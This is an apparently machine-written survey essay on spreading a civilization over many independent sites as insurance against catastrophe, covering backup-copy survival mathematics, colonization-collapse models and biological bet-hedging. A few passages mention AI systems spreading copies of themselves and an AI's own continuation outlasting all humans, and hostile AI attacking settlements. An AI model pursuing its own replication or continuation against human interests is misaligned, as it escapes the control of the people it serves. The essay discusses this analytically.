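# Expansion as insurance against self-made catastrophe: bet-hedging, growth-optimal betting and AI-driven dispersal

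## The argument that spreading out protects a civilization from itself

Expansion as insurance is the idea that a civilization able to destroy itself becomes safer by spreading over several places, each able to carry on if all the others perished. Writers on space settlement and the search for extraterrestrial life developed it. Its defenders can also point to biology, where scattering offspring over varied conditions sometimes helps a lineage survive bad years, and to the mathematics of betting, which deals with how much of a fortune to stake at once. Advanced AI has made the idea more pressing because machines that mine, build and repair without people might make spreading cheap. AI systems, unlike people, can also spread by running more copies of themselves on more computers.

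The basic argument is that a civilization living in one place can end through one mistake. SpaceX (2026), the rocket company that absorbed Elon Musk's AI company xAI in February 2026, makes a version of this argument in its prospectus. It says that life on a single planet leaves humanity open to threats it can neither predict nor control, and that settling other worlds would bring "species-level redundancy". The Cato Institute's *SpaceX*, a commentary on the share sale, argues that the only meaningful hedge is to become two civilizations and then several. Both texts focus on natural disasters such as asteroids and a dying sun. A self-made catastrophe, one that a civilization brings on through its own technology, conflicts or errors, is harder to insure against because colonists take their weapons, software and habits with them.

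The hazard of a given loss is its probability per century. At a constant hazard of 1%, a civilization with a single home has a 90% chance of lasting a thousand years, a 37% chance of lasting ten thousand, and about one chance in 23,000 of lasting a hundred thousand. Wright, Mullan and colleagues (2014) concluded more generally, in *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies*, that under any fixed risk per unit of time, extinction comes eventually.

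### Sites, expansion and kinds of disaster

A *site* is a place that could survive on its own if every other place perished. *Security Among The Stars*, an essay from a 2022 summer fellowship at the Swiss Existential Risk Initiative, warns that a settlement that cannot sustain itself may not survive a disaster elsewhere. A Moon base that depends on deliveries from Earth is therefore not a site, but a sealed, self-sufficient shelter under a mountain might be one, at least for some disasters.

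*Dispersal* means placing self-sufficient copies or branches of a population, civilization or AI system in separate places. *Spatial expansion* means spreading to new physical places, such as habitats, planets or stars. *Computational expansion* means running more copies of AI systems on more hardware, on Earth or off it. Either kind of expansion can happen without dispersal. For example, ten thousand copies of a model can all run in one building.

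How much dispersal helps depends on the disaster:

- A *local catastrophe* destroys one site and leaves the others untouched. A nuclear war on Earth that never reaches a self-sufficient city on Mars is an example.
- A *shared-cause failure* is the loss of many sites through one flaw or event common to them all. Suppose every settlement runs its air supply on the same control software, and the same bug stops the air everywhere. Engineers call this common-mode failure.
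- A *system-wide catastrophe* starts at a single site and destroys every site. One settlement might build a hostile AI system that then attacks all the rest.

*Security Among The Stars* reviews the widely accepted extinction risks and finds a similar split. Settling other planets would immediately remove some, such as supervolcanoes, but would not change the risk from rogue AI. Much of the remaining safety would depend on keeping a local catastrophe from setting off others elsewhere.

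### The five premises

Laid out in full, the argument has five premises.

1. Any one site runs a lasting risk of destroying itself.
2. Sites fail largely independently.
3. A new site adds little risk to the others.
4. AI makes expansion possible soon and at small cost.
5. What survives elsewhere is what was worth insuring.

The conclusion that people draw is to expand widely and fast.

The word "lasting" is important in premise 1. Wright and colleagues think the hazard should grow with technology, or at least not fall, and they offer a sequence of one new danger per century: nuclear war, then an engineered virus, then a runaway greenhouse, then self-replicating nanobots. But if the hazard were 10% this century and halved every century after, a civilization that never left home would have about an 81% chance of surviving forever, and expansion could do little for it beyond the first few centuries.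 So the argument has most force for someone who thinks the hazard does not fade over time.

The large numbers come from premise 2. If two sites each have a 1% chance of failing in a given century and fail independently, the chance of losing both in that century is one in 10,000. With three sites, it is one in a million. (A theorem about backup copies gives the number of sites needed to survive forever.) Multiplying the probabilities this way is wrong if the sites can fail from a shared cause. Wright and colleagues base their case for independence on distance. They argue that once signals between colonies take a good part of a lifetime, or longer than cultures take to change, no one can coordinate the colonies, so no single collapse can spread through them all. That is reasonable for colonies around different stars, but Mars is never much more than twenty light-minutes away, and a settlement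 there would probably use Earth's software, follow Earth's news and take Earth's side in quarrels.

System-wide catastrophes are the problem for premise 3. Wright and colleagues expect a colony at another star to remove the danger of interplanetary war, among others, but a civilization faces that danger only once it has settled a second planet.

The best recent defence of premise 4 comes from Ivliev (2026), in *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter*. A human colony needs life support, medicine, heavy shielding and a working society, whereas machine seeds can be small, lie dormant for ages and fail in large numbers without ending the programme. Ivliev puts the kinetic energy of a 10 kg probe moving at 1% of the speed of light at about 12.5 gigawatt-hours, or half a day's output from a one-gigawatt power station. This figure excludes the energy needed to build the probe,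 brake at the far end and operate there. The journey would also be slow, taking ten thousand years to cover 100 light-years at that speed.

Whether colonies are worth their cost also depends on the alternatives. In the discussion under *Security Among The Stars*, one reader guessed that very good shelters on Earth would be far cheaper than colonies and bring most of the same benefit. Another replied that one careless resident can break a bunker's isolation, whereas distance keeps a space colony isolated. This reply has some force for pandemics but much less for software, which can be sent by radio.

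### "Widely" and "fast" are separate claims

"Widely" concerns how many sites there should be and how far apart, while "fast" concerns timing. Someone can accept all five premises and still reject the claim that expansion should be fast.

Wright and colleagues themselves show that a civilization can spread widely without spreading fast. To find the longest time that settling the galaxy could take, they imagined a civilization whose ships travel at one ten-thousandth of the speed of light, whose colonies each launch one ship every 10,000 years, and whose technology never improves. Even this civilization fills the galaxy in at most 100 million to a billion years. They require only that colonies typically last longer than the gap between successful launches, which sets a minimum pace for expansion but gives no reason to go as fast as possible.

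The case for expanding quickly has to rest on the risk that delay adds. At a hazard of 1% per century, putting off the second site by fifty years adds about half a percentage point to the risk of losing everything. At 20% per century, it adds about eleven points. Whether the delay is worth that risk depends on what the fifty years would make possible, perhaps safer AI systems or settlements that do not all depend on one supplier. Adding sites also becomes much less urgent after the second. If sites fail independently and each faces a 1% hazard per century, a second site removes 99% of the chance of total loss within a century, and the hundredth removes almost nothing.

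### What the policy covers

Premise 5 hides a choice about what to insure, and the candidates come apart in practice.

Proposals for spreading out usually aim to protect human beings, which takes the most resources. Colony ships might carry conscious people or people in suspended animation, and Wright and colleagues also allow for ships carrying only machinery for raising humans from embryos or genetic material. Protecting a civilization's knowledge takes far fewer resources. Ivliev's probes could carry genomes, cultural archives, scientific models and manufacturing recipes, though the civilization would survive only in a limited sense if nobody were left to read them.

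Values are harder to carry to distant colonies. Wright and colleagues expect these colonies to develop distinct cultures that share only what they inherited from a common origin. They consider this an advantage, because one bad decision cannot then spread to all of them. But the same divergence is equally a reason to doubt that the colonists' descendants will care about what the founders cared about. Distance therefore undermines premise 5 even as it supports premise 2, at least for anyone who wanted to preserve a particular way of life.

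The last candidate is an AI system's own continuation. Copies of a model could operate around other stars for a million years with no human alive anywhere. That would be a complete success for the AI system, and perhaps for people who regard such systems as their heirs, but a complete failure for anyone who supported expansion to protect human beings.

### Where the idea came from

Ivliev traces the idea that expansion preserves life to Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, a Russian rocket theorist working around 1900, who thought that life's value created a duty to spread it through the cosmos. The idea later became part of the debate over the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why such an old galaxy shows no sign of other civilizations. Michael Hart argued in 1975 that a spacefaring species should settle the galaxy quickly, and concluded from the lack of any sign of one that the Milky Way holds no other.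 A common reply was that civilizations destroy themselves, perhaps because the technology for leaving a planet always arrives together with the technology for wrecking it. Sebastian von Hoerner discussed that possibility, also in 1975. Frank Tipler then strengthened Hart's argument by adding self-reproducing probes, and Carl Sagan and William Newman warned that such probes, left unchecked, could spread through the galaxy like an infection.

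Wright and colleagues' 2014 defense of Hart answers the self-destruction reply with the clearest statement of the insurance argument in the scientific literature. They claim that existential threats to a spacefaring species "decrease with its size". One self-sufficient colony in the solar system protects the species from war on a single planet, climate change and asteroid impact. A colony at a nearby star adds protection from interplanetary war and from a catastrophe involving the home star. Once the species has spread over a good fraction of the galaxy, even supernovae and gamma-ray bursts cannot destroy it.

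This is convincing as a list of local catastrophes, but Wright and colleagues are less convincing on "berserkers", self-replicating machines that destroy life across the galaxy. They answer, first, that colonies on the far side would have had millions of years to advance before the machines arrived, and second, that berserkers able to overcome even those colonies would themselves amount to a galaxy-spanning civilization. The second answer is fair in an argument about whether astronomers should expect to see *somebody*, but it doesn't show that spreading out would protect the species that the machines replaced.

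AI appeared in this literature as early as 1988, when Rudolf Albrecht worried that humans might become passengers in the systems that carried them into space. Michael Garrett has since proposed that rapid AI development may destroy civilizations before they are securely settled on more than one planet. Ivliev's paper is partly a reply to Sergey Popov, who argued in 2026 that rational AI would see little point in large-scale expansion, and that dispute remains open.

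### What companies have announced and what they have built

Most of the present activity is in orbital computing, and most of it is still at the planning stage. In January 2026, SpaceX applied to fly up to one million satellites as data centres. According to the US communications regulator's notice, *Space Bureau Accepts for Filing SpaceX’s Application for Orbital Data Centers* (FCC, 2026), the company called the system a first step towards a civilization that can harness the Sun's full power, and asked for exemption from deployment deadlines. The regulator approved the satellites, now named Starmind, on 25 November. According to Smith's *FCC Approves Elon Musk’s One Million Orbital Data Centers* (2026), SpaceX must deploy one satellite by 2033, a tenth of the total by 2035, half by 2038 and the rest by 2040. As of August, the company planned to launch the first in late 2027, according to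 Open Magazine's *SpaceX-Nvidia Orbital AI Supercomputer* (2026). The Next Web reported that Google plans two test satellites by early 2027 and that Blue Origin has applied to fly 51,600. Forethought's *Will We Really Put Data Centers in Space?* (2026) counts twelve working satellites in China's Three-Body constellation, which has run one of Alibaba's language models in orbit. Forethought's researchers estimate that launch costs about $1,500 per kilogram and would have to fall to about $100 for orbital data centres to match those on the ground. Leaving transformative AI aside, they doubt that orbit will hold a meaningful share of the world's computing before 2030.

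Settlement is further off. In a statement on the merger with xAI, quoted by Fortune (2026), Musk said orbital data centres would pay for "self-growing bases on the Moon, an entire civilization on Mars" and expansion beyond. *Elon Musk's proposed pay package in SpaceX's IPO filing* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that a large share award to Musk depends partly on a permanent Mars colony of at least a million people, and that estimates of the timeline range from several decades to never. In February Musk wrote that SpaceX had already shifted its focus to a city on the Moon. The company's own risk disclosure, quoted in Reuters' *SpaceX says unproven AI space data centers may not be commercially viable* (2026), describes both orbital computing and industry on other worlds as early-stage work that may never be commercially viable.

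No one has yet built a second site, and a million Starmind satellites would not be one. Present designs provide no way to replace a dead chip in orbit, so in Forethought's model an orbital data centre loses about 9% of its computing power each year and goes out of service after five years. If launches from Earth stopped, the constellation would wear out within a few years.

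## How many independent sites long survival requires

If sites fail independently, a civilization needs only a few of them to last a very long time. The standard result comes from *Indefinite survival through backup copies* (Sandberg and Armstrong, 2012). In its model, every site has the same probability m of being destroyed in a given period, whatever happens to the others. After each period the survivors replace every lost site, so the civilization ends only if all its sites are destroyed in the same period. The examples below use a period of one century and m = 10%.

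### Why no fixed number lasts forever

The chance that one century destroys all N sites is m^N, and the chance of getting through that century is 1 − m^N. Surviving forever means getting through every century in turn, so its probability P is a product with no last term:

P = (1 − m^N(1)) × (1 − m^N(2)) × (1 − m^N(3)) × …

Here N(t) is the number of sites in century t. If N never changes, whether it is three or three million, every factor is the same number below 1, and the product shrinks to zero.

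The chance of survival eventually falls to zero, but this can take a very long time. Three sites, each with a 10% risk of loss per century, have a 99.9% chance of surviving each century and about a 37% chance of surviving a thousand centuries. With six sites, the chance of surviving a thousand centuries is about 99.9%. The table shows how many sites are needed for a 99% chance of survival over two horizons.

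| Risk to each site per century | Sites for 1,000 centuries | Sites for 1,000,000 centuries |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3 | 4 |
| 10% | 5 | 8 |
| 50% | 17 | 27 |
| 90% | 110 | 175 |

Surviving a thousand times longer requires three more sites if the risk at each site is 10%, and ten more if it is 50%. The number of sites needed depends far more on that risk than on how long the civilization hopes to last.

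### How slowly the number of sites can grow

The chance of surviving forever stays above zero only if the risk of total loss is below 100% in every century and the risks for all centuries, m^N(1) + m^N(2) + …, add up to a finite number. The risk therefore has to keep falling, fast enough to keep that sum finite.

One way to manage this is to add a site every period. In *Survival Strategies*, Eubanks (2008) calculated the odds for data stored on hard drives. If each drive has a 50% chance of failing in a year, and the owner adds one drive a year and replaces any that fail, the data has about a 29% chance of lasting forever. If the yearly risk is 10%, the chance is 89%. But adding one site a century would mean having a million sites after a million centuries, which is far more than necessary.

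Sandberg and Armstrong proved that logarithmic growth is enough. Let N(t) = log_a(t). The risk of total loss in century t is then m^(log_a t), which equals t^(log_a m). The sum of these risks over all centuries is finite only if the exponent is below −1, which means a must be between 1 and 1/m. If m is 10%, a must be less than 10. If a is exactly 10, the risk in century t is 1/t, and these risks add up to infinity, though very slowly.

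With a = 5, the civilization adds a site each time its age multiplies by five, and it has only about nine after a million centuries. The formula gives zero sites in the first century, because the logarithm of 1 is zero, so suppose instead that the civilization begins with one site and adds another in centuries 5, 25, 125 and so on. Its chance of surviving forever is then about 44%. Most of the danger comes early, with a 34% chance of losing everything in the first four centuries, when there is only one site. A civilization that begins with three sites and grows at the same pace has eleven after a million centuries and a 99.2% chance of lasting forever.

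So the first few sites are worth having early, but later ones are not urgent. Sandberg and Armstrong point out that the number of copies can grow at most with the cube of time, because the settled region expands in three dimensions no faster than light. If sites fail independently, survival requires only much slower growth.

The schedule that starts with one site requires steady replacement of lost sites. The ninth site arrives in century 390,625 and the tenth more than 1.5 million centuries later. In between, nine sites that each face a 10% risk per century lose an average of 0.9 sites a century, so the civilization has to found about 1.4 million replacements.

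The paper's formula for the copying rate seems to contain an error. It gives the rate as log_a(n+1) divided by m·log_a(n), which falls towards 1/m. At a 10% risk, each site would then have to become ten every century, and safer sites would need *more* copying, which can't be right. Replacing m with 1 − m, the share of sites that survives a century, gives a rate that falls towards 1/(1 − m), so at the same 10% risk each survivor has to become about 1.11 sites. The paper's qualitative conclusion, that the required rate is bounded and declines over time, still holds.

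All of this assumes that sites fail independently. If there is any constant risk of losing every site at once, however small, the chance of surviving forever goes back to zero, as both papers acknowledge.

### Safer sites can replace extra sites

By the same arithmetic, cutting the risk to each of three sites from 10% to 4.6% per century reduces the chance of total loss as much as adding a fourth site.

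The number of sites need not grow if the risk m keeps falling in proportion to t^(−α), where a larger α means a faster fall. With N sites and replacement every century, the risk of total loss then falls in proportion to t^(−αN). The sum of these risks over all centuries is finite whenever αN is greater than 1, so any fixed number of sites above 1/α is enough.

If α = ½, the risk to each site is 10% in the first century, 1% in the hundredth and 0.1% in the ten-thousandth. Three sites then have about a 99.7% chance of surviving forever. Two sites fall exactly on the boundary and are certain to fail eventually, but they have an 87% chance of lasting a million centuries.

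Sandberg and Armstrong conclude that more sites are needed. They replace ordinary time with a clock that slows as the risk falls, so that the risk per tick stays constant, and then apply the logarithmic rule to the ticks. For any α below 1, this makes the number of sites grow in proportion to (1 − α)·log(t). That is enough, but it is more than a civilization needs if it replaces lost sites every century. Each tick covers more centuries as the clock slows, and applying the rule tick by tick assumes that nobody replaces a lost site until the tick ends. At α = 1, they say that a single extra copy suffices, which agrees with the century-by-century calculation, although the slowed clock would require the number of sites to grow without limit there too.

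Wright and colleagues expect that the risk won't fall, in which case a civilization has to rely on having many sites. But someone who thinks a century of safety work could halve the risk at every site should compare the cost of that work with the cost of another colony. With three independent sites, halving the risk at each cuts the chance of losing all three to an eighth.

### When founding a site takes centuries

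Sandberg and Armstrong assume in a footnote that copying is much faster than destruction. This is reasonable for files but a bold assumption for cities on other planets, which might take centuries to become self-sufficient. Other sites can fail in that time.

In 1969 Richard Levins published a simple model of a species living in scattered patches of habitat, which Robledo and Bustamante (2025) restate in *Generalizing the Levins metapopulation model to time varying colonization and extinction rates*. If p is the share of patches that the species occupies, c the rate at which occupied patches colonize others and e the rate at which local populations die out, then p changes at the rate cp(1 − p) − ep. The factor 1 − p is there because landing on an occupied patch does not increase p. The species persists only if c is greater than e, in which case p settles at 1 − e/c. If each site launches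 new ones at twice the rate at which sites fail, half the available places will be empty in the long run.

The Levins equation treats the share of occupied sites as a smooth quantity, so it leaves out the chance events that can wipe out a small number of sites. In *Extinction times for birth-death processes*, Doering, Sargsyan and Sander solved a version that counts individual sites. They present it as an epidemic model, in which infected people follow the same mathematics as occupied sites. The average time to extinction grows exponentially with the total number of sites when founding outpaces loss, but only logarithmically when loss outpaces founding.

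The table applies their exact formula to sites that last ten centuries on average, with every place occupied at the start. The last row gives the rough figures under prompt replacement.

| How often each site tries to found another | Average time to extinction, 10 places | Average time to extinction, 20 places |
|---|---|---|
| Every 20 centuries | 37 centuries | 48 centuries |
| Every 5 centuries | 139 centuries | 693 centuries |
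| Every century | 1.25 million centuries | 1 trillion centuries |
| Prompt replacement | 10 billion centuries | 10^20 centuries |

Doubling the number of sites lets a civilization that founds them slowly survive eleven centuries longer. The speed that matters here is how fast it rebuilds sites relative to how fast it loses them. A civilization with ten sites that can rebuild within a century is much better off than one that puts all its resources into reaching its twentieth site and takes two thousand years to replace any site that fails.

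A population can survive periods when extinction outpaces colonization. Robledo and Bustamante let both rates vary over time and found that the population persists if colonization exceeds extinction on average over every sufficiently long period. If colonization is ahead over some long periods and behind over others, they could prove only that the share of occupied sites repeatedly comes arbitrarily close to zero. With a finite number of sites, one such drop could wipe out the population.

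Carroll-Nellenback, Frank and colleagues (2019) applied the same balance to the whole galaxy in *The Fermi Paradox and the Aurora Effect*. They found that when settlements have limited lifetimes, the galaxy can reach a steady state in which some habitable systems stay empty and large unsettled regions surround long-lived clusters of settled systems.

### Colonies that collapse and scatter

In the cases so far, a disaster either destroys a site completely or leaves it alone. A group of probabilists has studied disasters that leave a few survivors, with ants as a typical example. A colony grows until it collapses, and the survivors either stay together or scatter to found new colonies. The drawback of scattering is that a hundred colonies suffer a hundred times as many collapses as one, and a small colony is easier to wipe out than a big one.

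Machado, Roldán-Correa and Schinazi (2015), in *Colonization and Collapse*, found that scattered colonies still survive more easily than a single colony under their assumptions. In their model, individuals reproduce at a constant rate, each colony collapses at random moments, and each member survives a collapse with probability p, independently of the rest. Let g be the birth rate minus the death rate, divided by the rate of collapse. A single colony can survive indefinitely only if p is greater than e^(−g). Many colonies need only p greater than 1 − g, which is always a lower threshold, and they can survive at any p above zero once g reaches 1. At g = 0.9, a single colony needs 41% of its members to survive a typical collapse, while scattered colonies need 10%. Some colonies go a long time without collapsing and grow very large, producing enough founders of new colonies to make up for all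 those that failed young. This requires unlimited room. Machado and colleagues proved that on any finite network of sites the population eventually dies out, just as it does with a fixed number of backup copies.

The advantage also depends on colonies facing independent conditions. Schinazi (2014), in *Does random dispersion help survival?*, gave each new colony its own randomly drawn birth rate and compared this with a population whose members all share one changing environment. Suppose nine environments in ten allow no births and the tenth allows two births for every death. A population that shares its environment dies out, because births average only 0.2 per death. A population whose colonies each draw their own environment can survive if colonies last on average more than 0.8 of an individual's lifetime before scattering again.

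Scattering helps less when a collapse kills members one after another and stops at the first survivor, as a predator stops when it is full. *Evaluating dispersion strategies in growth models subject to geometric catastrophes* (Junior, Machado and Roldán-Correa, 2020) models such collapses in colonies that gain members at a constant rate, λ per average interval between collapses, whatever their size. With two new places available after each collapse, even a perfect allocation of founders gives the same chance of survival as staying together. Junior and colleagues called this "a big surprise" and could offer no intuitive reason for it. With three places, a perfect allocation always helps, but founders that choose at random sometimes land on the same spot, where all but one of them die. At λ = 4, random scattering cuts the chance of extinction from 37.5% to about 34% when p is 0.4, but raises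 it slightly, from 6.3% to 6.6%, when p is 0.8. The risk rises in the second case because a large colony facing a mild disaster is already fairly safe, and scattering breaks it up into fragile new ones.

Even when extinction is certain whether a population scatters or stays together, one strategy may last longer than the other. Junior, Machado and Roldán-Correa (2023), in *Extinction time in growth models subject to geometric catastrophes*, found that neither strategy always lasts longer. With λ = 1, two places and perfect allocation, scattering prolongs the population's life if p is below about 0.27 and shortens it if p is between that and 0.5. At p = 0.4, a population that stays together lasts five times the average interval between collapses, compared with 3.8 times for one that scatters.

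Disasters at the other extreme are equally likely to leave any number of survivors, from none to all but one. Amaya, Junior and colleagues proved in *Growth Models Under Uniform Catastrophes* (2026) that a single colony always dies out under these conditions, however fast it grows. Scattered colonies can survive if λ is greater than 5.03 with two places available after each collapse, 3.43 with three and 2.30 with ten. The threshold is 2 with unlimited places, so most of the benefit comes from the first few places.

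| Who survives a collapse | Staying together can work if | Scattering can work if |
|---|---|---|
| Each member, with probability p (growth per head) | p > e^(−g) | p > 1 − g |
| Everyone after the first survivor (constant growth λ) | p > 1/(λ + 1) | p > 1/(λ + 1) with two places and perfect allocation; p > 1/(λ² + λ + 1) with unlimited places |
| Any number short of all, equally likely (constant growth λ) | Never | λ > 5.03 with two places; λ > 2 with unlimited places |

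Long-term survival depends on how a colony grows as well as on the type of disaster. If each member survives a disaster independently but the colony grows at a constant rate rather than in proportion to its size, a single colony has no chance of surviving forever, according to *Extinction time in growth models subject to binomial catastrophes* (2023).

These thresholds don't apply directly to space settlement, because every one of these models assumes that a single survivor can found a colony. That may be true of an ant queen, or perhaps a self-copying machine, but a human settlement that had to make its own medicine and electronics would need thousands of people, and a handful of refugees from a collapsed site probably couldn't found a new one. The models therefore overstate the benefit of scattering when the founders are human. They are more informative about which conditions matter: independent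 risks, room to spread, and disasters severe enough that staying together offers little protection.

The newest work in this line, *Catastrophe-dispersion models in random and varying environments across generations* (de Lima and Machado, 2026), drops the assumption that conditions stay the same. It lets growth, the frequency of collapse and the odds of survival change from one generation of colonies to the next, with all colonies in a generation facing the same conditions. Survival depends on the average *logarithm* of the number of new colonies that each collapsing colony can expect to found. Suppose that number alternates between 3 in good generations and 0.3 in bad ones. Every pair of generations then multiplies the expected number of colonies by 0.9, so the population is certain to die out even though the ordinary average is 1.65. Raising the bad figure from 0.3 to 0.34 is enough to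 give the population a chance of surviving. Raising the good figure instead would take an increase from 3 to 3.4, ten times as large, to get the same effect.

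## Bet-hedging: what biology says about spreading risk

In de Lima and Machado's model, survival depended on an average of logarithms, so one poor generation could cancel out a very good one. The same arithmetic applies to any lineage whose numbers multiply from year to year. Biologists have used it to work out when spreading risk helps a lineage. They have also found that many organisms scatter their offspring for reasons unrelated to safety.

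### Why multiplying growth follows the geometric mean

Suppose 100 plants increase to 150 in a good year, and a bad year then cuts them to 90. The arithmetic mean (the ordinary average) of the two growth factors, 1.5 and 0.6, is 1.05, which would mean growth of 5% a year, yet the population has shrunk. The geometric mean, the square root of 1.5 × 0.6, or about 0.949, is the constant yearly factor that gives the right final size. A steadier lineage with factors of 1.1 and 0.95 has a lower arithmetic mean, 1.025, but it grows from 100 plants to 104.5 over the two years.

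For T years with growth factors w₁ to w_T, the geometric mean is

G = (w₁ × w₂ × … × w_T)^(1/T)

When the swings are fairly small, the geometric mean G is close to A − V/(2A), where A is the arithmetic mean and V the variance. A lineage can therefore raise G by accepting a lower arithmetic mean if the variance falls enough. A single year with no survivors makes the product of the yearly growth factors zero, and G with it. Haaland and Botero (2019) point out in *Alternative responses to rare selection events are differentially vulnerable to changes* that such a year hardly moves the arithmetic mean over many generations, so that mean understates the danger.

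### Two kinds of hedge, and insurance

Bet-hedging means accepting a lower arithmetic mean success in return for less variation, and so a higher geometric mean. Haaland, Wright and colleagues (2018) explain its two main forms in *Short‐term insurance versus long‐term bet‐hedging strategies as adaptations to variable environments*. In *conservative* bet-hedging, every individual does moderately well in all conditions. For example, a plant that makes fewer but larger seeds has fewer offspring in good years but loses a smaller share of them in bad ones. In *diversified* bet-hedging, relatives differ from one another, as when a plant's seeds sprout in different years, so the same conditions don't hurt all of them. A civilization could hedge conservatively by hardening every site, or diversify by building sites that differ in location or design.

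*Insurance* here has a narrower meaning than usual: a safety margin that raises the average result within one generation. A small bird in winter needs to be light enough to dodge predators by day and fat enough to stay warm at night. A little too much fat makes it slightly easier to catch, but too little can kill it, so birds that carry some extra do better on average. This is not a hedge, because the birds don't give up any of their average result.

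Haaland and colleagues calculated how much each strategy adds to the safety margin when mistakes in one direction are much worse than in the other. Insurance accounted for most of the margin. Conservative hedging widened it by a further 27% when conditions varied mildly, but by only 1.6% when they varied widely, because diversification was then providing the protection. When mistakes in both directions are equally bad, diversification pays off only if the ideal trait value varies from one generation to the next by more than an individual can tolerate. If it varies by twice that tolerance (measured in standard deviations), offspring should differ by about 1.7 times the tolerance.

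By this standard, much of what people might call hedging against catastrophe is prudence. A spare air supply makes a settlement better off on average, so it would be worth having even if geometric means didn't matter.

### Hedging pays when relatives share their bad years

If half the plants in the earlier example had a growth factor of 1.5 and the other half 0.6 every year, good and bad luck would average out within the year. The lineage would grow by a steady 5% a year, with no year-to-year variation to hedge against.

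Spreading over separate places brings a lineage closer to this situation. In the table, each place has good and bad years equally often, independently of the others, and the lineage redistributes its offspring evenly among the places every year without loss.

| Number of places | Long-run growth per year |
|---|---|
| 1 | −5.1% |
| 2 | −0.2% |
| 3 | +1.6% |
| 10 | +4.0% |
| Very many | Almost +5% |

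The population in any one of these places would die out if cut off from the rest, but three of the places together support a growing lineage. If all the places had their bad years at the same time, growth would stay at −5.1% no matter how many places there were.

Haaland and Botero's model of riverside birds shows how widespread a disaster has to be before hedging is worthwhile. Predators take more chicks from higher nests, while floods destroy all the nests they reach below a fixed height. A nest on the ground produces the most chicks in a dry year, and a nest just above flood level produces 60% of that number every year. Suppose each bird breeds once and floods come one year in four. By their formula, nesting high gives faster long-run growth only if a flood reaches more than 87% of nests. If floods come one year in ten, it has to reach more than 99%.

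They also simulated the evolution of populations of up to 5,000 birds over 2,000 generations. High nesting evolved when floods were frequent and widespread and birds bred only a few times in their lives. But when floods came one year in twenty and birds had few broods, low-nesting birds often took over during the long dry spells, and many of these populations died out when the floods returned. So competition in quiet times can remove a protection before it is needed. Hedging populations coped well with the extremes of the past but were vulnerable to a sudden increase in severity, such as floods higher than their nests.

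### A rich habitat and a safe one

Hedging can have surprising value even with only two habitats. In an example from the biologists Jansen and Yoshimura, a rich habitat multiplies a population by 0.7 one year in three and by 1.2 in the other two. A safe habitat multiplies it by 0.98 every year, so a population living only there halves about every 34 generations and eventually dies out.

If a lineage places a fraction f of its offspring in the rich habitat, its growth factor is 0.98 − 0.28f in a bad year and 0.98 + 0.22f in a good one. Its long-run growth rate is therefore

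⅓ ln(0.98 − 0.28f) + ⅔ ln(0.98 + 0.22f)

This is highest when f is about 0.85.

| Share in the rich habitat | Arithmetic mean growth | Long-run growth |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | −2.0% | −2.0% |
| 50% | +0.7% | −0.07% |
| 85% | +2.5% | +0.35% |
| 100% | +3.3% | +0.27% |

Sending 15% of offspring to a habitat where no population can last makes the lineage grow faster. After a thousand generations, a lineage with this mix is about 33 times its original size, compared with 14 times for one that stays entirely in the rich habitat. But a lineage shrinks if less than 53% of its offspring are in the rich habitat, so an even split is too cautious. *Geometric‐Mean Fitness Does Not Correspond to Long‐Term Survival Probability* (2025) also found that the best mix for growth may not be the best for survival.

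A remote outpost that drains resources every year could therefore be worth keeping, even if growth is the only goal. The example works because the safe habitat has no bad years. An outpost that failed whenever the home site did would drain resources without providing any benefit.

### How quickly descendants should become different

Organisms diversify at very different rates. Many plants produce a mixed set of seeds every time they reproduce, while a typical microbe switches to an alternative form about once in a thousand births. Ratcliff, Hawthorne and Libby (2014), in *Courting disaster*, built a simulation to find out when each rate is advantageous.

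The organisms came in two types, A and B, which differed only in the disasters that killed them. The population lived in patches. At each time step there was a chance, 10% in most runs, of a disaster that killed every A or every B in some of the patches. The survivors then bred until the patches were full again. One lineage switched type at every birth, and its rival switched only occasionally.

When each disaster was equally likely to kill either type, the fast switcher always did better. Its advantage was greatest when a single disaster hit much of the population. Frequent disasters also helped it. Small patches helped too, because a group of ten slow switchers often had no members of the surviving type when disaster struck.

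The result changed when each disaster had a 90% chance of killing the same type as the previous one in that patch. Slower switching then usually won, because most offspring belonged to the type that had just survived. Fast switching kept an advantage only when disasters affected a very large share of the population and the rival switched very rarely.

Ratcliff and colleagues compared this pattern with 22 published examples and found none that contradicted it. Bacteria and other parasites that vary their surface proteins tend to switch slowly, and an immune system that has recognized one protein keeps attacking it. Desert plants facing widespread drought diversify in every generation. This evidence is suggestive rather than strong, because there is little data on how often disasters strike in nature. Ratcliff and colleagues estimated each example's position themselves and call their estimates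 hypotheses.

"Fast" here describes how soon descendants differ, not how soon they occupy new places. A civilization that founded a hundred identical settlements in ten years would be expanding quickly but diversifying slowly. In the model, making settlements different early works better if each century brings a new kind of danger, while copying whatever has just survived works better if the same kind of disaster keeps returning. The model includes no penalty for variety, but settlements with incompatible equipment would find it harder to trade parts or help each other in an emergency.

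Movement between patches also reduced the fast switcher's advantage when disasters were unpredictable. Relatives in different patches no longer faced the same disaster, so it mattered less whether they were the same type. Separation and variety can partly replace each other, as long as the disasters are local.

### Seeds that wait

Seed dormancy spreads offspring over time instead of space. In a model from *Why there are so many definitions of fitness in models* (Smith, Doulcier and colleagues, 2026), seeds that germinate in a drought year leave no offspring, so a lineage whose seeds all germinate dies out in the first drought. Some of the seeds that stay in the soil survive and can germinate in a later year.

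Leaving out crowding, the best share to germinate is easy to calculate. Let q be the chance of a good year, Y the number of seeds that a germinated seed produces in one, and v the chance that a dormant seed survives the year. Long-run growth is highest when the share germinating is

g = (qY − v)/(Y − v)

as long as qY is greater than v. If four years in five are good, Y is 10 and v is 0.9, about 78% of seeds should germinate. As Y becomes very large, the answer approaches q itself, so the plant should commit a share of its seeds equal to the chance of a good year.

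Field evidence for bet-hedging varies in strength. *The Bet-Hedging Strategies for Seedling Emergence of Calligonum mongolicum* (2018) covers a shrub in the Minqin desert of north-western China, where strong spring winds bury young plants or blow the sand from around them. About 40% of seedlings emerged in spring and a further 7% in late summer or early autumn, which the study interprets as hedging. But these percentages alone can't show that late emergence lowers the plant's average success and raises its long-run growth. The evidence is stronger for annual plants in the Sonoran Desert. *Predicting evolutionarily stable strategies from functional responses of Sonoran Desert annuals* (2019) calls delayed germination the classic example of bet-hedging and says that earlier work there has clearly demonstrated it.

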